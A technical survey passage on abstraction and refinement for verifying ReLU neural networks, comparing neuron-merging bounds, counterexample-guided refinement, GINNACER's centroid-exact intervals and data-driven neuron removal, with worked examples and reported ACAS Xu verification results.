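Liu, Xing and colleagues (2022), in *Abstraction and Refinement*, keep those two lowering copies together and need only the labels raising and lowering, so the network at most doubles in size. Two labels are enough because they determine the sign of each weight. A weight between two neurons is positive if their labels match and negative if they differ. Adding the outgoing weights of two neurons with the same label therefore never mixes signs.

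### The merge rule

Two neurons can merge if they are in the same layer and the same class. The merged neuron gets its weights as follows:

- **Incoming weights:** for each neuron in the previous layer, the larger of the two original weights if the class is raising, and the smaller if it is lowering.
- **Outgoing weights:** for each neuron in the next layer, the sum of the two original weights.

For networks with biases, Liu and colleagues take the larger or smaller bias in the same way as for incoming weights.

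The output can only rise or stay the same, for the following reasons.

1. Suppose a group of raising neurons has values v₁, …, vₙ. Each incoming weight of the merged neuron is at least as large as the corresponding weight of every neuron in the group. If the incoming values are non-negative, its weighted sum is also at least as large as each of theirs. Its value v̄ is therefore at least as large as every vᵢ.
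2. Suppose the group connects to a neuron in the next layer through positive weights w₁, …, wₙ. Then w₁v₁ + … + wₙvₙ ≤ (w₁ + … + wₙ)·v̄, so the weighted sum of that neuron rises or stays the same. Since the weights are positive, that neuron is raising. If the weights are negative, the inequality is reversed and the neuron is lowering.
3. So no raising neuron in the next layer loses value and no lowering neuron gains any. By the definition of the labels, the network's output cannot fall.

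For a group of lowering neurons, v̄ is no larger than any vᵢ, and the rest of the argument is the same with the directions reversed. Each further merge never lowers the output, so the merged network's output is an upper bound on the original's however many neurons we merge.

This argument requires merging only neurons of the same class. Changing the sign of the second outgoing weight in the running example gives ReLU(2x₁ − x₂) − 3·ReLU(x₁ − 2x₂), where the first neuron is raising and the second is lowering. Merging them would give an outgoing weight of 1 − 3 = −2, so the output could never be positive, but the true output at (1, 1) is 1.

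The method needs non-negative values in step 1. Only the first hidden layer can receive negative values, which come from the network's inputs, and these can make the bound unsound. For example, both neurons in ReLU(−x) + ReLU(−2x) are raising. Merging them keeps the larger incoming weight, −1, and adds the outgoing weights to get 2, so the merged network computes 2·ReLU(−x). At x = −1, the original network returns 3 but the merged network returns 2.

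Elboher and colleagues state the inequality for every input, although their explanation of the worked example relies on non-negative values. Manino and colleagues point out that the method cannot handle negative inputs, so they apply their extra input layer first. That layer adds two ReLUs per input, which is a small increase for an ACAS Xu network but a large one for an image classifier. If the inputs have natural limits, they suggest rescaling them instead. For example, we can subtract each input's lowest possible value and absorb the difference into the first layer's biases.

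With non-negative inputs, the argument doesn't depend on which inputs a property allows, so the abstract network is a global upper bound even if a particular property guided the choice of neurons to merge. Merging as far as possible leaves at most four neurons in each hidden layer, regardless of the layer's original width.

### Upper and lower bounds for the running example

In the running example, f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂) + 3·ReLU(x₁ − 2x₂), both outgoing weights are positive and lead to the output. Both neurons are therefore in the same class, and neither needs splitting. The larger weight from x₁ is 2, the larger weight from x₂ is −1, and the outgoing weights add up to 4. The upper bound is

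f(x₁, x₂) ≤ 4·ReLU(2x₁ − x₂)

For the lower bound, we apply the method to −f. Its outgoing weights are −1 and −3, so both neurons are lowering and we take the smaller incoming weights, 1 and −2. This gives −f ≤ −4·ReLU(x₁ − 2x₂), and so

f(x₁, x₂) ≥ 4·ReLU(x₁ − 2x₂)

| Input | f | Interval weights | Split by sign | Crude bound [0, 5x₁] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 8 | [2, 30] | [4, 20] | [0, 15] |
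| (2, 1) | 3 | [0, 18] | [0, 12] | [0, 10] |
| (1, 1) | 1 | [0, 6] | [0, 4] | [0, 5] |
| (1, 2) | 0 | [0, 0] | [0, 0] | [0, 5] |

Both merging methods give the hidden neuron the same smallest and largest values, so the improvement comes entirely from the outgoing weight. An interval network passes on the average of the merged values, so its outgoing weight has to cover the whole doubled hull, [2, 6]. The one-sided method only needs a value v̄ at least as large as both merged values. Replacing both with v̄ gives 1·v̄ + 3·v̄ = 4·v̄, so the weight is always 4.

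The sum of n weights always lies between n times the smallest and n times the largest. So for a group with positive outgoing weights in a network with one hidden layer, the sum never gives a wider interval than the scaled hull. The two methods agree if all the outgoing weights are equal. For example, if we write the second neuron as ReLU(3x₁ − 6x₂), both outgoing weights are 1, and both methods give [0, 16] at (3, 1).

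Even so, the sign-split intervals are wider than the crude ones at two of the four inputs. The upper bound at (3, 1) is 20 because the abstraction gives both neurons the value 5, although the one with the larger outgoing weight actually has the value 1. The two bounds also require two abstract networks, one for f and one for −f.

### Refinement and the counterexample-guided loop

Each refinement step takes one neuron out of a merged group and recomputes the weights, so the network grows by one neuron. Elboher and colleagues use these steps in a loop called counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, a technique originally developed for checking models of hardware and software.

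1. Merge neurons to build an abstract network N̄.
2. Ask a verifier whether N̄ exceeds c on any allowed input. If it doesn't, the property holds for N.
3. Otherwise, run N on the input x that the verifier returns. If N(x) > c, x is a real violation.
4. If N(x) ≤ c, x is a spurious counterexample. Refine N̄ and return to step 2.

On the square where both inputs run from 0 to 3, the maximum of the running example is 15 and that of its upper bound 4·ReLU(2x₁ − x₂) is 24, both at (3, 0). If the limit is 25, the verifier proves the property on the abstract network, which has a single ReLU. If the limit is 14, the verifier may return (3, 0), which is a real violation because the original network outputs 15 there. If the limit is 20, the same input is a spurious counterexample because 15 is below the limit. Splitting the merged neuron then restores the original network, and the verifier proves the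 property on it.

The loop always ends if the verifier does. Merges happen only in step 1, and each refinement undoes some of them, so there can be only finitely many refinements. If no intermediate network is enough to decide the property, the loop eventually undoes every merge. The abstract network then computes the same function as N and has no spurious counterexamples. But this network can have four times as many hidden neurons as N, so a long series of refinements can take longer than verifying N directly.

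To choose which neuron to split off, Elboher and colleagues run both networks on the spurious counterexample. For each incoming connection of each original neuron, they multiply the difference between the original and merged weights by the difference between the original and merged neurons' values. They split off the neuron with the largest product.

In their example, three raising neurons have incoming weights of (1, −2), (4, −1) and (2, −3), so the merged neuron has weights (4, −1). At the spurious counterexample (1, 0), the original values are 1, 4 and 2, and the merged value is 4. The largest products are 3·3 = 9 for the first neuron, 0 for the second and 2·2 = 4 for the third, so the rule splits off the first neuron. The rule is a heuristic that ignores outgoing weights, although these determine how much an error in a neuron's value affects the output. If one split doesn't remove the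 counterexample, the loop needs several.

The order of merges complicates refinement. Liu and colleagues show that the order affects the abstract network when merges take place in neighbouring layers, whereas Elboher and colleagues treat the network as determined by the partition alone. Suppose the raising neurons a and b feed the raising neurons c and d, with weights of 1 from a to c, 3 from a to d, 3 from b to c and 1 from b to d.

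- Merging a and b first gives weights of 4 to both c and d. Merging c and d then keeps the larger, which is 4.
- Merging c and d first gives weights of 3 from both a and b. Merging a and b then adds them, which gives 6.

Suppose we merged in the first order and later split a from b while c and d stay merged. Recomputing the weights from the original network gives 3 for each, or 6 in total. If a and b have similar values, the refined bound is looser than the one it replaced, though still sound. Liu and colleagues avoid this by recording the dependencies between merges and undoing a merge only when no remaining merge depends on it.

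A "no violation" answer from the loop still relies on the verifier having no bugs. In 2025, Elboher and colleagues combined abstraction with proofs that a separate program can check.

### Experiments with Marabou

Elboher and colleagues tested the loop with Marabou, a complete verifier built around the Reluplex algorithm. They checked two properties on each of the 45 ACAS Xu networks, for a total of 90 queries, with a limit of 20 hours per query. Marabou solved 35 queries alone and 58 with abstraction. On the queries both versions solved, the median time fell from 63,671 seconds (almost 18 hours) to 1,045 seconds (about 17 minutes).

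The abstract networks that settled these queries had 385 neurons on average, more than the 310 in an original ACAS Xu network, counting inputs and outputs. Elboher and colleagues suggest that the abstract networks were still easier to verify because many of the original neurons remained merged.

They also compared two ways of choosing the first abstract network. Maximal merging continues until no two neurons in a layer share a class. Cautious merging first samples inputs that the property allows. It then repeatedly merges the pair whose incoming weights differ least, and stops when the abstract output exceeds the limit on one of the samples. Cautious merging should need fewer refinements, but maximal merging was almost always faster overall. Its early networks are very coarse, and Marabou could probably rule them out quickly. In the runs with maximal merging that finished, the final network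 averaged 268.8 neurons, 13% fewer than the original 310.

The results were mixed on a second set of 900 queries, which tested whether changing each input by up to 0.1 could make the second-best advice overtake the best. Marabou solved 893 without abstraction but only 805 with it. On the queries solved both ways, abstraction reduced the median time from 15.07 to 0.026 seconds, and the final networks averaged 104.4 neurons.

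Liu and colleagues compared the merging strategies again on similar robustness queries, with smaller input changes and a one-hour limit. The table gives the number of queries solved out of 900 for each size of change.

| Largest input change | Maximal merging | Cautious merging | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 884 | 892 | 888 |
| 0.02 | 731 | 815 | 881 |
| 0.03 | 368 | 497 | 893 |
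| 0.04 | 233 | 327 | 886 |

Here cautious merging solved more queries than maximal merging at every setting, so the earlier result doesn't hold for all properties. The two strategies' final networks averaged 684 to 887 hidden neurons, more than twice the original 300. Liu and colleagues attribute this partly to the fourfold splitting. Their own method, which splits less, produced networks averaging 210 to 271 hidden neurons. It can also replace a neuron with a constant bound on its value, but that bound, and therefore the abstraction, is valid only for the inputs a query allows.

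The first experiment's 20-hour limit is also long by current standards. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) lists times for many ACAS Xu queries. Most are under a minute, and the fastest verifiers often need less than three seconds. The queries and computers differ, so these times are not directly comparable with the 2019 ones. Still, the 2019 results show how much abstraction helped one verifier of that time, not whether it would help a current one.

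### Reusing earlier searches

The basic loop discards everything the verifier derived about one abstract network before starting on the next. The method in *Neural Network Verification using Residual Reasoning* (Elboher, Cohen and Katz, 2022) keeps some of this information.

Marabou searches by picking a ReLU and checking its active and inactive cases separately. Suppose it shows that an abstract network has no violation when the merged raising neuron v is active, but then finds a spurious counterexample with v inactive. Refinement splits v into v₁ and v₂. Residual reasoning then rules out violations in the refined network where both are active.

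To see why, suppose such an input existed. The abstract output is at least as large as the refined output, so the same input would also be a violation in the abstract network. The weighted sum of v is at least as large as those of v₁ and v₂, so v would be active too, and the verifier has already ruled this out. When the verifier later considers the case where v₁ is active, it can set v₂ to inactive without searching the branch where v₂ is active.

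Under the merge rule, v is active whenever v₁ or v₂ is active, so the same argument rules out any violation in which at least one of them is active. Using this stronger conclusion would let the verifier skip more branches.

The shortcut applies only if the verifier has made the same choices in both searches for the other neurons in the same and earlier layers. It must also have already set every raising neuron in later layers to active and every lowering neuron in those layers to inactive.

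The test covered 24 properties on each of the 45 ACAS Xu networks, or 1,080 queries, with a limit of two hours. Residual reasoning reduced the number of timeouts from 125 to 102. It was faster on 188 queries and slower on 119, not counting differences of less than five seconds. The average search visited 5.6 states instead of 7.2, a reduction of 21.5%. Maintaining the extra information took 82 of the 885 seconds in an average run. The method requires changes inside the verifier, whereas the original framework works with any verifier.

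### Tightening the property as well as the network

A merged network often returns much larger numbers than the original on every allowed input. Cohen, Elboher and colleagues compensate by raising the output limit in *Tighter Abstract Queries in Neural Network Verification* (2022). If the merged network's output N̄(x) is always at least d above the original's output N(x), then proving N̄(x) ≤ c + d also proves N(x) ≤ c.

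Their example is the network 3·ReLU(10x) + 4·ReLU(x), with x between 20 and 21 and an output limit of 800. Its output is at most 714, so the property holds. Merging the neurons gives 7·ReLU(10x), which ranges from 1,400 to 1,470 and exceeds the limit everywhere. But the two outputs differ by at least 1,400 − 714 = 686, so the merged network's limit can be 800 + 686 = 1,486. The merged network's output stays below this limit, which proves the property without refinement.

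In general, the method computes a lower bound L on the abstract output and an upper bound U on the original output over the allowed inputs, and sets d = max(0, L − U). It repeats this after each refinement.

However, this can never prove a property that U alone does not. If L ≤ U, then d = 0 and the limit stays the same. If L > U, suppose the verifier proves that N̄(x) ≤ c + L − U for every allowed x. Since N̄(x) ≥ L, this gives L ≤ c + L − U, so U ≤ c. The bound U had therefore already proved the property, as in the example, where 714 is below 800. If U > c, the raised limit is below L, so every allowed input counts as a counterexample for the abstract network.

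Cohen and colleagues nevertheless measured a large improvement. On 900 robustness queries for the ACAS Xu networks, with a two-hour time limit, the loop finished 397 without the raised limit and 851 with it. Over all their tests, which included three networks that recognise handwritten digits, the number finished rose from 1,618 to 2,674. On one of the digit networks, it fell from 595 to 529.

They attribute the improvement to the tightened property. The calculation suggests that much of it may come from computing U, and their comparison of bounding methods fits this. With U and L from plain interval propagation, the new tool finished 397 ACAS Xu queries, the same number as the original loop. It finished 833 with DeepPoly, which computes linear bounds for each neuron, and 851 with symbolic bounds. A fairer test would let the original loop check whether U ≤ c before it starts merging.

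## Making the abstraction exact at a chosen input

The two merging methods don't let the user choose where the intervals are tight. Often one input matters more than the rest, such as the centre of the region that a safety property covers. Manino and colleagues therefore designed GINNACER (Global Interval Neural Network Abstractions with Center-Exact Reconstruction), which gives the exact output at one chosen input, the centroid, and sound bounds everywhere else. The journal version of their paper appeared in 2023, and they also released a Python library that computes the abstraction.

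For a network f and a centroid c, the abstraction g has to meet three requirements:

1. **Global soundness:** f(x) ∈ g(x) for every input x.
2. **Reduced nonlinearity:** g is itself a neural network, with no more ReLUs than f.
3. **Exactness at the centroid:** g(c) contains only f(c).

In the running example, the local formula 5x₁ − 7x₂ meets the last two requirements for the centroid (3, 1) but is unsound outside its region. GINNACER starts from such a formula and adds a correction that makes it sound everywhere.

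### Switching every neuron off at the centroid

The construction rests on an identity that holds for every number z:

ReLU(z) = ReLU(−z) + z

If z is positive, the right-hand side is 0 + z. If z is negative, it is −z + z = 0.

Let z be a neuron's weighted sum. GINNACER splits the neuron's output into ReLU(r) + t, where r and t depend on the neuron's state at the centroid:

- If z ≥ 0 at the centroid, then r = −z and t = z.
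- If z < 0 at the centroid, then r = z and t = 0.

In both cases r is zero or negative at the centroid, so ReLU(r) is zero there. Manino and colleagues call this way of writing the layer its inactive canonical form. In matrix notation, let A be a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each neuron active at the centroid and a 0 for the others, and let S = I − 2A. Then r = S(Wx + b) and t = A(Wx + b).

The rewritten layer computes the same function with the same number of ReLUs. But its output at the centroid now comes entirely from t, which is affine, so we can replace the ReLUs with bounds without losing exactness there.

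### Bounds for one layer

For the lower bound, GINNACER drops ReLU(r). This term is never negative, so the neuron's output is at least t, with equality wherever r ≤ 0.

As a function of z, this bound is a tangent to the ReLU, with slope 1 if the neuron is active at the centroid and slope 0 if it is inactive. The ReLU is convex, so its tangents stay below it for every z. *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (2023) uses the more general fact that a tangent plane to a convex lower bound is also a sound lower bound. CROWN typically chooses between the same two slopes, but it bases the choice on a range [l, u] for z, which it has to compute from a box of inputs.

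The upper bound cannot be a straight line, because a line that stayed above the ReLU for every z would need a slope of at least 1 on the right and at most 0 on the left. This is why Fast-Lin's upper line is sound only between l and u. GINNACER instead keeps some ReLUs in the upper bound and reduces their number by letting a group of neurons share one.

Let D be a group of neurons in one layer. For each input j of the layer, let Vⱼ be the largest weight that any neuron in D has on that input in its formula for r. Let u be the largest bias in those formulas. The shared sum is

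r̂ = V₁x₁ + … + Vₘxₘ + u

If none of the layer's inputs is negative, r̂ is at least as large as r for every neuron in the group. The output of neuron i therefore satisfies

tᵢ ≤ outputᵢ ≤ tᵢ + ReLU(r̂)

Elboher and colleagues, and Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal, merge neurons with essentially the same rule of taking the largest weights, but they replace the neurons' values with a single value. In GINNACER, each neuron keeps its own affine term tᵢ, and the shared ReLU only limits how far the neuron's output can rise above that term.

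GINNACER keeps the layer exact at the centroid by accepting a group of neurons only if r̂ ≤ 0 there. The shared ReLU is then zero at the centroid, and the two bounds coincide. A group of one neuron always meets this condition, so at least one valid partition exists.

The rule doesn't use the outgoing weights, so neurons that push the output in opposite directions can share a group. GINNACER therefore doesn't need the copies that can quadruple the number of neurons in the sign-splitting method. The upper and lower bounds on the output also use the same shared ReLUs, whereas sign-splitting needs a separate abstract network for each bound.

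### The running example with centroid (3, 1)

The network f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂) + 3·ReLU(x₁ − 2x₂) has weighted sums of 5 and 1 at the input (3, 1), so both neurons are active. The construction takes four steps.

1. Flip both neurons. Their new sums are r₁ = −2x₁ + x₂ and r₂ = −x₁ + 2x₂, and their affine terms are t₁ = 2x₁ − x₂ and t₂ = x₁ − 2x₂.
2. Take the larger weight on each input. This gives r̂ = −x₁ + 2x₂.
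3. Test the group at the centroid. There r̂ = −3 + 2 = −1, so the two neurons can share a ReLU.
4. Combine the bounds with the outgoing weights 1 and 3. The affine terms add up to 5x₁ − 7x₂, and the shared ReLU gets the weight 1 + 3 = 4.

The abstraction is

g(x₁, x₂) = [5x₁ − 7x₂, 5x₁ − 7x₂ + 4·ReLU(−x₁ + 2x₂)]

| Input | f | Interval weights | Split by sign | GINNACER, centroid (3, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
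| (3, 1) | 8 | [2, 30] | [4, 20] | [8, 8] |
| (2, 1) | 3 | [0, 18] | [0, 12] | [3, 3] |
| (1, 1) | 1 | [0, 6] | [0, 4] | [−2, 2] |
| (1, 2) | 0 | [0, 0] | [0, 0] | [−9, 3] |

The margin is 4·ReLU(2x₂ − x₁), which is zero wherever x₂ is at most half of x₁. The abstraction is therefore exact throughout the region where both neurons are active, not only at the centroid. In general, a layer that receives exact values returns exact values wherever all its shared sums are zero or negative.

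We can calculate how far from the centroid the abstraction is guaranteed to stay exact. The shared sum is −1 at (3, 1), and changing each input by up to δ raises it by at most 3δ, so the output stays exact for changes of up to 1/3. The centroid (2, 1) gives the same abstraction, but the shared sum there is 0, so the guaranteed range is zero, and at (2, 1.1) the margin is already 0.8.

At (1, 2), GINNACER is looser than both merging methods, which are exact there because their merged neuron is inactive. The affine terms that GINNACER keeps are 0 and −3 at this input, and the shared ReLU is 3. The first neuron therefore has the interval [0, 3] and the second has [−3, 0], although both neurons output 0. Multiplying the second interval by 3 and adding the first gives [−9, 3].

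As with the merging methods, the result depends on how we write the network. If we write the second neuron as ReLU(3x₁ − 6x₂) with an outgoing weight of 1, the shared sum becomes −2x₁ + 6x₂ and its outgoing weight becomes 2. The group still passes the test at (3, 1), where the new sum is 0. But the abstraction is now exact only where x₂ ≤ x₁/3, and at (2, 1) it gives the interval [3, 7] instead of the exact value.

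### When the merge is refused

At the centroid (1, 1), the first neuron is active with a weighted sum of 1, and the second is inactive with a weighted sum of −1. GINNACER negates only the first sum, so r₁ = −2x₁ + x₂ and r₂ = x₁ − 2x₂. Taking the larger weight for each input gives r̂ = x₁ + x₂. At the centroid, r̂ is 2, so GINNACER does not merge the two neurons.

Each neuron has one positive and one negative weight in its formula for r, and the negative one keeps the sum below zero at the centroid. Taking the larger weight on each input leaves only the two positive weights.

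With each neuron in its own group, the abstraction is

g(x₁, x₂) = [2x₁ − x₂, ReLU(2x₁ − x₂) + 3·ReLU(x₁ − 2x₂)]

The upper bound is f itself and needs both of the original ReLUs. The lower bound is still below f at some inputs, because it drops the ReLU of every neuron, including neurons that don't share their ReLU with any other. In the first hidden layer, we could make these neurons exact by reusing the ReLUs from the upper bound, without adding new ones.

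At the centroid (1, 3), both neurons are inactive and GINNACER flips neither. The shared sum is 2x₁ − x₂, which is −1 there, so the merge is valid and

g(x₁, x₂) = [0, 4·ReLU(2x₁ − x₂)]

This upper bound is the same as the one from the sign-splitting method. The choice of centroid determines both the number of ReLUs that remain and the region where the intervals are tight:

| Centroid | ReLUs | (3, 1) | (2, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 2) |
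|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 1 | [8, 8] | [3, 3] | [−2, 2] | [−9, 3] |
| (1, 1) | 2 | [5, 8] | [3, 3] | [1, 1] | [0, 0] |
| (1, 3) | 1 | [0, 20] | [0, 12] | [0, 4] | [0, 0] |

All three are sound on the whole quadrant, so we can intersect their intervals. Intersecting the first and third gives the exact output at every test point except (1, 1), where it gives [0, 2]. But evaluating both takes two ReLUs, as many as the original network has.

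### Why negative lower bounds stay

Neither neuron can be negative, so replacing each neuron's lower bound t with max(0, t) would be sound and at least as tight as the bound that gives −9. But this would bring back the ReLU that GINNACER removed from any neuron active at the centroid, because t is that neuron's full weighted sum. With the centroid (3, 1), clipping both neurons makes the lower bound equal to f.

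In this example we could clip the final output once instead, because f is never negative. That changes [−2, 2] to [0, 2] and [−9, 3] to [0, 3]. The clip takes one ReLU, so the total is again two.

Neurons that are inactive at the centroid already have a lower bound of zero, so they need no clipping. If k of a layer's n neurons are active there and GINNACER forms h groups, clipping every lower bound brings the total to h + k ReLUs. This is fewer than the original n only if there are fewer groups than inactive neurons.

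### Handling negative inputs

Like the earlier merge rules, the shared sum is sound only if the layer's inputs are non-negative. Only the first hidden layer can receive negative inputs, so Manino and colleagues put their extra input layer in front of it. That layer replaces each network input x with ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), and the first hidden layer's weight matrix changes from W to [W, −W] so that its weighted sums stay the same.

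This layer fixes the failure in the earlier counterexample, ReLU(−x) + ReLU(−2x), where merging gave an upper bound of 2 at x = −1 although the true output is 3. Write p = ReLU(x) and q = ReLU(−x). The weighted sums become −p + q and −2p + 2q, and taking the larger weight on each of p and q gives the shared sum −p + 2q. With the centroid x = 1, both neurons are inactive and the group is valid. The upper bound at x = −1 is now 2·ReLU(2) = 4, which is sound.

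The extra layer adds two ReLUs per input, which can be more than the original network has. For example, Manino and colleagues tested a network that detects anomalies in the sound of industrial machines. It has 640 inputs and 1,032 ReLUs, so the layer would add 1,280 more. Their theorem on the three requirements does not count these added ReLUs.

They also suggest leaving the first hidden layer unchanged and starting the abstraction at the second for networks whose inputs have natural limits. But this is sound for any inputs, because the second hidden layer receives only ReLU outputs. In the sound network, it would keep 128 ReLUs instead of adding 1,280.

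### Chaining the layers

Only the first abstracted layer receives exact values. Later layers receive a lower and an upper bound for each input, so GINNACER applies interval propagation to the shared sums (weights V, biases u) and the affine terms (weights AW, biases Ab). Each group has one row of V and one entry of u. The propagation gives an upper bound on each r̂ (upper r̂) and two bounds on each t (lower t and upper t).

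A neuron's new lower bound is its lower t, and its new upper bound is its upper t plus the ReLU of its group's upper r̂.

To prove that a layer is sound, we assume that its true inputs lie within the given bounds. The true inputs are also non-negative, although their lower bounds may be negative.

1. Each neuron's output is at least its true t, which is at least the lower t.
2. Each neuron's true r is at most the true r̂ of its group, because the inputs are non-negative. The true r̂ is at most the upper r̂, and the ReLU preserves this order.
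3. The true t is at most the upper t, so the output ReLU(r) + t is at most the new upper bound.

By the earlier argument for chained layers, the whole abstraction is then sound for every input.

To be exact at c, the abstraction also needs the right centroid for each layer, because that layer's flips and groups depend on it. GINNACER runs the original network on c and uses the values that enter each layer as that layer's centroid. When the abstraction's input is c, the first layer's shared sums are all zero or negative, so its lower and upper bounds both equal the true values. These values are the second layer's centroid, so that layer is exact for the same reason, as is every later layer up to the output.

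To see why the layers have to be aligned, add a neuron to the running example and consider F = ReLU(f − 5). At (3, 1) f is 8, so the new neuron is active, and GINNACER bounds F by

[lower f − 5, upper f − 5 + ReLU(5 − lower f)]

At the centroid this gives the exact value, 3. If we had instead prepared the new neuron for (1, 1), where f is 1 and the neuron is inactive, its bounds would be 0 and ReLU(upper f − 5). The interval at (3, 1) would then be [0, 3], so a single misaligned layer is enough to lose exactness.

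In the same example, the bounds loosen quickly away from the centroid. At (1, 1) the first layer gives f the interval [−2, 2], so f − 5 lies in [−7, −3]. Ordinary interval propagation would apply the ReLU to this interval and return exactly 0, whereas the aligned layer returns [−7, 4].

Most of this looseness comes from the identity ReLU(z) = ReLU(−z) + z. The upper bound is computed as if both terms in the sum could be large at the same time, which loses precision in the same way as interval arithmetic on x − x. If z lies in [−1, 1] and the neuron is active at the centroid, the layer returns [−1, 2], although the exact range of the ReLU is [0, 1]. So a GINNACER layer can widen an interval even if it merges no neurons. Manino and colleagues nevertheless measured margins several orders of magnitude smaller than those of the two merging methods, even far from the centroid, and they attribute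 this to the alignment.

The output layer has no ReLU, so it needs only interval propagation. The published pseudocode also applies the ReLU steps to this layer, which would be wrong for negative outputs. If the true output at the centroid were −1, the pseudocode would return 0.

### Choosing the groups

Fewer groups mean fewer ReLUs, but Manino and colleagues consider it infeasible to find the best partition. They use a simple greedy procedure for each layer:

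1. Put every neuron in its own group.
2. Take the first group and try to merge it with each later group in turn. Compute the shared sum of the combined group at the centroid.
3. If the sum is zero or negative, keep the merge. Otherwise leave the two groups separate.
4. Move on to the next remaining group and repeat.

One pass is enough because if the procedure rejects merging two groups, it would also reject merging them after either group had grown. This holds because adding neurons to a group can only raise its largest weights and bias, and the layer's centroid has no negative entries.

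The result can still have more groups than necessary. Suppose a layer without biases has the centroid (1, 1) and four neurons that are inactive there, with weights (0, −3), (2, −5), (0, −1) and (4, −5). The procedure merges the first two, whose shared sum is 2 − 3 = −1. It must then keep the third and fourth in separate groups, which makes three groups in total. Merging the first with the third and the second with the fourth would also give shared sums of −1, but with only two groups. The procedure would find this partition if the neurons came in a different order.

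The procedure also does not use the similarity between neurons, although Manino and colleagues point out that merging similar neurons gives smaller margins. The cautious strategy of Elboher and colleagues uses similarity but becomes slow in wide layers, while the random merging of Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal is faster. GINNACER's procedure is a compromise that accepts any merge that passes the test.

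For a layer with n neurons and m inputs, the procedure tests between n − 1 and n(n − 1)/2 merges. Each test compares two sets of m weights and evaluates the shared sum at the centroid, so the total running time is O(n²·m). A layer of 50 neurons needs at most 1,225 tests. The widest layers that Manino and colleagues abstracted have 4,608 neurons and need up to 10.6 million tests.

Evaluating the abstraction on an input takes O(n·m) operations per layer, the same order as the original network. GINNACER does not speed up evaluation because it reduces the number of ReLUs but not the number of neurons a layer passes on. For example, if all 50 neurons of a layer are active at the centroid and form a single group, the abstract layer has one ReLU instead of 50, but it still computes 50 affine terms, each with a lower and an upper bound, plus the shared sum. The reduction therefore helps mainly with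 analyses whose running time depends on the number of ReLUs, such as complete verification by case splitting.

Users can also give up some of this reduction for tighter intervals. If they leave the first few layers unchanged, those layers pass on exact values, and fewer layers add margins.

### Limits of the method

According to Manino and colleagues, the method works only for ReLU networks, cannot remove as many neurons as the merging methods because of its test at the centroid, and has small margins only near the centroid.

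They expect that it could be extended to other activation functions with changes to the construction. The sigmoid, for example, is not convex, so a tangent is no longer a global lower bound. Its tangent at zero is ½ + z/4, which exceeds 1 for z above 2, while the sigmoid never reaches 1.

Leaky ReLU raises a different problem because its outputs can be negative, which makes the shared sum in the next layer unsound. The shift that Sotoudeh and Thakur use would fix this only on a bounded region. GINNACER could still separate an affine term from a ReLU, since leaky ReLU with a slope of 0.5 for negative values equals 0.5z + 0.5·ReLU(z).

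The second limit can leave most of a layer's neurons unmerged. For a demonstration network with one input and two hidden layers of 64 neurons each, GINNACER reduced the first layer to 9 ReLUs but the second only to 55. The merging methods could reduce either layer to a few neurons, though with much wider intervals.

Because of the third limit, a question about an input far from the centroid may need a new abstraction with its own centroid. The old one is still sound there, but it may be too loose to be useful. Two later projects, *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) and the 2025 work on proofs by Elboher and colleagues, build the abstraction for a given set of inputs instead of a single centroid.

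## Removing neurons and adding their error back as an interval

The merging methods and GINNACER group neurons by their weights, while another family of methods uses the neurons' values. If a neuron's value barely changes over the inputs of interest, or closely follows another neuron's, we can delete the neuron and account for the error. The guarantee depends on whether we know the values from running the network on examples or from bounds that hold for a whole set of inputs.

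### Merging neurons that behave alike on data

*DeepAbstract* (Ashok, Hashemi and colleagues, 2020) runs the network on a finite set X of inputs, such as training images, and records each neuron's values as a vector with one entry per input. It then simplifies each hidden layer in three steps.

1. Sort the neurons' vectors into clusters with k-means, a standard algorithm for grouping nearby points.
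2. In each cluster, keep the neuron closest to the centre, with its incoming weights unchanged.
3. Give that neuron the sum of the cluster's outgoing weights and delete the others.

Let X be the four test points of the running example. The first neuron's vector is (5, 3, 1, 0) and the second's is (1, 0, 0, 0). If we merge the two neurons and keep the first, its outgoing weight becomes 1 + 3 = 4, and the network becomes 4·ReLU(2x₁ − x₂). This is also the upper bound from the sign-splitting method, but only because the first neuron is never smaller than the second on the quadrant. In general, the merged network's output can be too high at one input and too low at another.

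The error bound uses the Euclidean distance ε between the vectors of a deleted neuron and its replacement. Here ε = √(4² + 3² + 1²) ≈ 5.1. The second neuron's outgoing weight is 3, so the output error is at most about 15.3. The largest actual error on the four points is 12, at (3, 1).

The theorem covers only inputs in X. At (4, 2), which is not in X, f is 6 and the merged network returns 24, an error of 18. For the inputs in X, we could measure the error directly by running both networks.

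Two further theorems concern inputs near those in X, but neither gives a sound bound on the original network there. One compares the merged network's output at a changed input with the original's output at the unchanged input. Its formula also multiplies signed weights, so positive and negative terms can cancel. For the network ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), moving x from 0 to 1 changes the output from 0 to 1, but the product of the weights is 1·1 + 1·(−1) = 0, which would mean that changing x has no effect.

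According to the other theorem, the bounds that DeepPoly computes for the merged network also hold for the original once they are widened by ε. The proof assumes that ε limits the difference between neurons throughout the region, but Ashok and colleagues measure that difference only on X. Suppose the network is ReLU(x) + ReLU(2x) and X contains only 0. Both neurons are zero there, so ε = 0, and merging them can give 2·ReLU(x). For x between −1 and 1, the transferred bounds are [0, 2], but the original output reaches 3.

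In their experiments, even this incomplete error allowance limited how many neurons they could remove. They tested a network with six layers of 300 neurons on 200 images of handwritten digits. DeepPoly alone verified 197 images in 48 minutes. After they removed 14.7% of the neurons, up to 195 results transferred in 36 minutes. With 19.4% removed, DeepPoly still verified 196 images on the merged network, but none of the results transferred.

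### Replacing a neuron with a combination of others

*Syntactic vs Semantic Linear Abstraction and Refinement of Neural Networks* (Chau, Křetínský and Mohr, 2023) replaces a neuron with a weighted combination of several neurons in the same layer. Suppose a neuron's value on the data is close to α₁z₁ + … + αₖzₖ, where z₁, …, zₖ are the values of remaining neurons. The paper's tool, LiNNA, deletes the neuron and adds αⱼ times the deleted neuron's outgoing weights to those of neuron j. In the paper's example, the deleted neuron has outgoing weights (1, 2) and a remaining neuron with coefficient α has outgoing weights (−1, 3). The remaining neuron's weights become (−1 + α, 3 + 2α).

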